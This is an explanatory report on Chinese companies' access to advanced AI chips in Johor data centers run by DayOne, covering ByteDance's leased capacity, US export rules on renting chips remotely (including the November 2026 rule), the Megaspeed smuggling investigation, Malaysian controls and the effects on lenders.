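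ByteDance could therefore put several Aolani-sized clusters in its space at DayOne and still have most of the power left for TikTok. A company could hide a cluster of that size inside an ordinary-looking expansion, since 75 MW is about 9% of what ByteDance has booked. But the same capacity can also power video storage or shopping software, so having room for large AI clusters at DayOne is no reason to think ByteDance runs them there.

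It could also miss Chinese AI use. If Aolani rented space from DayOne in its own name and sold the computing power to ByteDance, the cluster would count as Aolani's capacity, not part of ByteDance's 838 MW. Someone looking for Chinese AI at DayOne would need to examine the smaller tenants, especially neoclouds, as well as the largest one.

### What would settle the question

A breakdown of DayOne's contracts by tenant, site and type of equipment would be the most useful disclosure. ByteDance is privately owned and has little obligation to publish one. DayOne has more reason to, because it would need American investors' trust if it revived its share offering. But it may know only how much power and cooling a tenant needs, not who logs in to the tenant's servers.

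Shipment records with serial numbers and delivery addresses would show whether advanced chips went to Nusajaya or Kempas, and who bought them. The Decoder reports that the United States asked in March 2025 for close monitoring of every shipment of high-end Nvidia chips to Malaysia. Server makers such as Aivres should have similar records. The chips could be moved after delivery, so an inspector would still need to check that they were in the building.

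An inspection would be hard to fake on a large scale, because 500 cabinet-sized systems are hard to mistake for ordinary servers. Inspectors could count the machines, compare their serial numbers with the shipment records and ask for proof of ownership. Satellite and drone images are easier to get, but they mostly show whether the cooling is running.

None of this would identify a company using the chips from another country. To do that, investigators would need the chip owner's rental contracts and access logs, and enough information about its customers to trace them to their parent companies. To find out whether ByteDance was training a new model or recommending videos, they would need further evidence, such as records of the jobs that ran on the machines. ByteDance and its cloud suppliers are the most likely to have those records, and DayOne, as the landlord, may never have seen them.

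## Do US and Malaysian rules allow Chinese companies to use AI chips in Johor?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company needed a US licence to own advanced AI chips in Johor but could generally rent them without one. Since 19 November, it has also needed a licence to rent them on a large scale, except for recommendation software like TikTok's. Malaysian law does not forbid either owning or renting the chips, and mainly controls those that leave the country.

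### Owning and renting before November 2026

US export controls still apply to American technology after it leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces them, can require a licence to ship a chip out of the United States, send it on to another country, or transfer it within a country. That gives BIS authority over chips in Johor, but before November it used that authority very differently for owners, users and landlords.

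The rules on owning chips depended mainly on where the owner was headquartered. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips are going. A Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance was therefore subject to the same requirement as ByteDance in Beijing. In May 2025, BIS cast doubt on whether the requirement still applied when it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement did still apply, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese parent could in practice buy the same chips without a licence.

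It could also rent them to Chinese customers. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. Aolani relied on this distinction when it said its customers did not own its chips. But BIS warned in May 2025 that a provider might need a licence if it knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

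A landlord such as DayOne had few obligations under these rules. It could be penalized for knowingly helping a tenant break them, but it did not have to find out who was using the tenant's servers.

### The November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added two licence requirements relevant to Johor, one based on who will use the chips and the other on where they are going.

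The requirement based on use applies to data centers anywhere in the world. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies, whether directly or through an intermediary. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. The requirement also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. ByteDance's Singapore and Malaysian units count as Chinese because its headquarters are in Beijing, even though its holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands.

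The "significant volume" is small. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A B200's is about 36,000. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Those B200s would fill fewer than five of the cabinet-sized systems in the Aolani plan and need about 0.7 MW, less than a thousandth of what ByteDance has reportedly booked from DayOne.

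Data centers that are networked to work as a unit count together toward the threshold, so splitting a cluster between buildings would not necessarily avoid it. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing power they provide to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

The location-based licence requirement now applies to advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS sees a high risk of smuggling in all five countries, and DayOne has or is building data centers in four of them. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

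The rule also covers existing clusters. A data center that was already providing a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". A data center that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, even though its chips arrived legally. BIS will consider applications to serve Chinese companies case by case rather than reject them all.

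The requirement based on use exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see. This exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance. But the same chips can often train chatbots too, so applying the exemption depends on someone knowing what the chips are being used for.

Cloud companies and chip sellers must do most of the checking, including finding out who owns or controls their customers. A wholesale landlord's duties are less clear. When an existing cluster starts serving Chinese companies, the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence. This rule plainly covers a cloud company that runs its own building. DayOne owns buildings but provides no computing power, so it could argue that its tenants are responsible for getting the licence. But this would be risky, because restrictions on a site could stop all its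 tenants from bringing in new American chips.

The rule may still change, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Because BIS did not write this one, companies may have to wait for licensing decisions to learn how the bureau interprets it.

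### One tenant, before and after

For example, a Beijing AI company might want to use 1,000 B200s in a hall in Johor. That is about three times the threshold and would take roughly 2 MW of power. The table shows whether the chips would need a US licence under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| The company's Malaysian subsidiary buys the chips | Licence | Licence |
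| A Malaysian cloud company buys them and rents them to the company for training AI models | No licence | Licence, because of both the location and the user |
| The same cloud company rents them to the company only for recommending videos | No licence | Licence to bring the chips to Malaysia, but not for the use |
| An American cloud company buys them and rents them to the company for training | No licence | Licence, because of the user |
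| An American cloud company buys them and rents them to an American customer | No licence | No licence, but the seller must report the transaction |

If the Malaysian cloud company had installed the chips last year, it would not have needed a licence to bring them in, but it would need one by February to keep renting them out for training. The American cloud company's case is the most relevant to Oracle, reportedly DayOne's second-largest customer. Oracle can still bring chips to Johor fairly easily, but it now needs a licence to rent large numbers of them to Chinese AI developers.

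Congress has considered going further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access directly. At present BIS has to regulate the chips, by requiring a licence for a change in who uses them. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, deals with smuggling. It would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and sellers to tell BIS if they learn that chips have been diverted. Neither bill had apparently become law by mid-November 2026. Lawmakers were then trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Wen (2026), *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*. Congress often uses that bill to pass measures that have stalled on their own.

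### Megaspeed and smuggling

A Chinese developer can use both rented and smuggled chips. When a chip is rented, it stays in Malaysia and someone in China uses it remotely. Smuggling means moving the chip itself to China, or to a buyer who is not allowed to own it, and was illegal long before November 2026. US investigators suspect that Megaspeed, whose Malaysian unit rented space from DayOne, diverted some Nvidia chips to China in addition to renting chips to Chinese customers.

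The investigation into Megaspeed began in 2024. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), US officials asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws.

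When BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in November, it cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that diversion had occurred, so the listing does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The seven companies nonetheless need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse.

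DayOne is not one of the seven, and its only known connection to the case is as the landlord of one of them, Speedmatrix. In the press report on their split, no US official accuses DayOne of anything. A member of Congress or a committee may have named DayOne elsewhere, but there is no public finding that it broke US rules.

### What Malaysia controls

Malaysia's main rule on AI chips targets smuggling. In July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, needed a permit. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods not on Malaysia's list of controlled items. Under that section, exporters must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice if they know, or have reason to suspect, that the goods will be misused. The ministry said at the time that it was considering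 adding the chips to the list.

The permit could make it harder to send servers from Johor to Shenzhen. It doesn't affect engineers in Shenzhen who use a server in Johor remotely, because only data crosses the border.

To build a data center in Johor, developers also need approval from both Malaysia's federal government and the state, which set up its own vetting committee in 2024. These reviews mostly cover land, electricity and water, and do not replace a US chip licence. DayOne could therefore get every Malaysian approval for a new campus, and its tenants could still be unable to install the chips they planned to use.

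The Malaysian government has chosen to cooperate with Washington. Two days after BIS released the rule for public inspection, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data-center operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026) reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that, after the Megaspeed listing, the ministry had Malaysia's investment agency tell operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. That instruction does not apply to Chinese tenants in general.

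Malaysia has a lot to lose by resisting. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was its largest foreign investor, at about RM60 billion across all industries, compared with about RM38 billion for China. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter controls on chips.

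### Should Chinese companies be able to rent the chips?

The case for restricting rentals is that a Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips in Johor just as it could on chips in Beijing. It can then download the model, since a trained model is a file. If the United States later cut off access to the chips, the developer would still have the model.

Nvidia's spokesman defended the Aolani deal by arguing that the old rules allowed this on purpose. That is largely right about the law before November, but it is a weaker argument for keeping that law, because BIS issued its first opinion on cloud computing in 2009, more than a decade before it restricted sales of AI chips to China.

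Nvidia also makes a commercial argument. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said for years that Chinese developers who cannot use American chips will use Huawei's, and that their money and software will help Huawei catch up. Renting abroad keeps them dependent on American technology and leaves the United States some control that it would lose if the chips were in China. The February deadline is an example of that control, since BIS could not enforce a threat to close clusters in China.

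How much this matters depends on how short of chips China is. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy to do the same work. A few large clusters in Johor could therefore add a lot to the computing power a Chinese developer can get at home.

The same shortage weakens Nvidia's argument in the short term. If Huawei can already sell nearly every AI chip it makes, customers who lose access to Johor will mostly have to wait or use less computing power. But over several years, their orders could help pay for new Chinese factories, which would strengthen Nvidia's argument. The disagreement is partly about how soon the most important AI models will arrive. Someone who expects them in the next two years has good reason to support restricting rentals now, even if that makes Huawei stronger later.

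US policy is not entirely consistent on this point. In January 2026 BIS began considering applications for licences to sell China certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them. The United States may therefore let a Chinese company own H200s in China but refuse a licence for it to rent them in Johor. The restriction makes more sense for Blackwell chips, which are much more powerful and have been easier for Chinese companies to get abroad.

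### Effects on lenders, Chinese companies and DayOne

Lenders had become cautious before the rule. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings after the US investigation became a concern. American banks that had lent to Bridge then tightened their loan documents to protect themselves if a tenant broke US law, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. DayOne began contacting its own lenders on 24 November, right after the Megaspeed listing, and promised to end the Speedmatrix contracts within 90 days. People familiar with the matter said DayOne would have to remove every link to Megaspeed before investors would reconsider its paused share offering.

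Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project predicted that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one person's guess, but half of the capacity DayOne has under construction would be about 660 MW.

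It is too early to see the effect on Chinese companies' chip budgets. The first full quarter under the rule will end in March 2027, and ByteDance, as a private company, does not have to publish its accounts. The rule gives Chinese companies a reason to move money from renting abroad to buying chips at home, though the shortage limits how much they can buy. Chinese companies that design their own AI chips will also find it harder to have them made at advanced factories abroad.

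Losing Speedmatrix matters little to DayOne, because its 18 MW was less than 2% of the capacity that customers were paying for in October. It would matter more if a major tenant could not get chips for space it had reserved. Take-or-pay contracts should protect DayOne when a tenant merely has no use for the space. They help less if the tenant cannot afford to pay, which is a greater risk with a small cloud company than with ByteDance, or if the contract lets either side withdraw when the law changes. DayOne has not made those terms public. The contracts also offer no protection when DayOne itself ends them, as it is doing with Speedmatrix.

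The chip rules put DayOne's unfinished buildings at more risk than its finished ones, where tenants already have their equipment. ByteDance can keep using advanced chips there to recommend videos. A new hall in Malaysia needs new chips, and any advanced ones will need a licence unless the buyer is an American company. DayOne's long contracts may therefore protect its income for some years without bringing the new orders it needs to expand.

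Tenants could fill some of the space with hardware that the rule does not cover, such as ordinary servers for storing videos and processing purchases, or less powerful AI chips, which can run many smaller models. Chinese AI chips are a less promising substitute. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. A Chinese company would also have little reason to send scarce Huawei chips to Johor for training when China has spare electricity. It might send some to serve customers in Southeast Asia, but that would probably require far less space than training large models.
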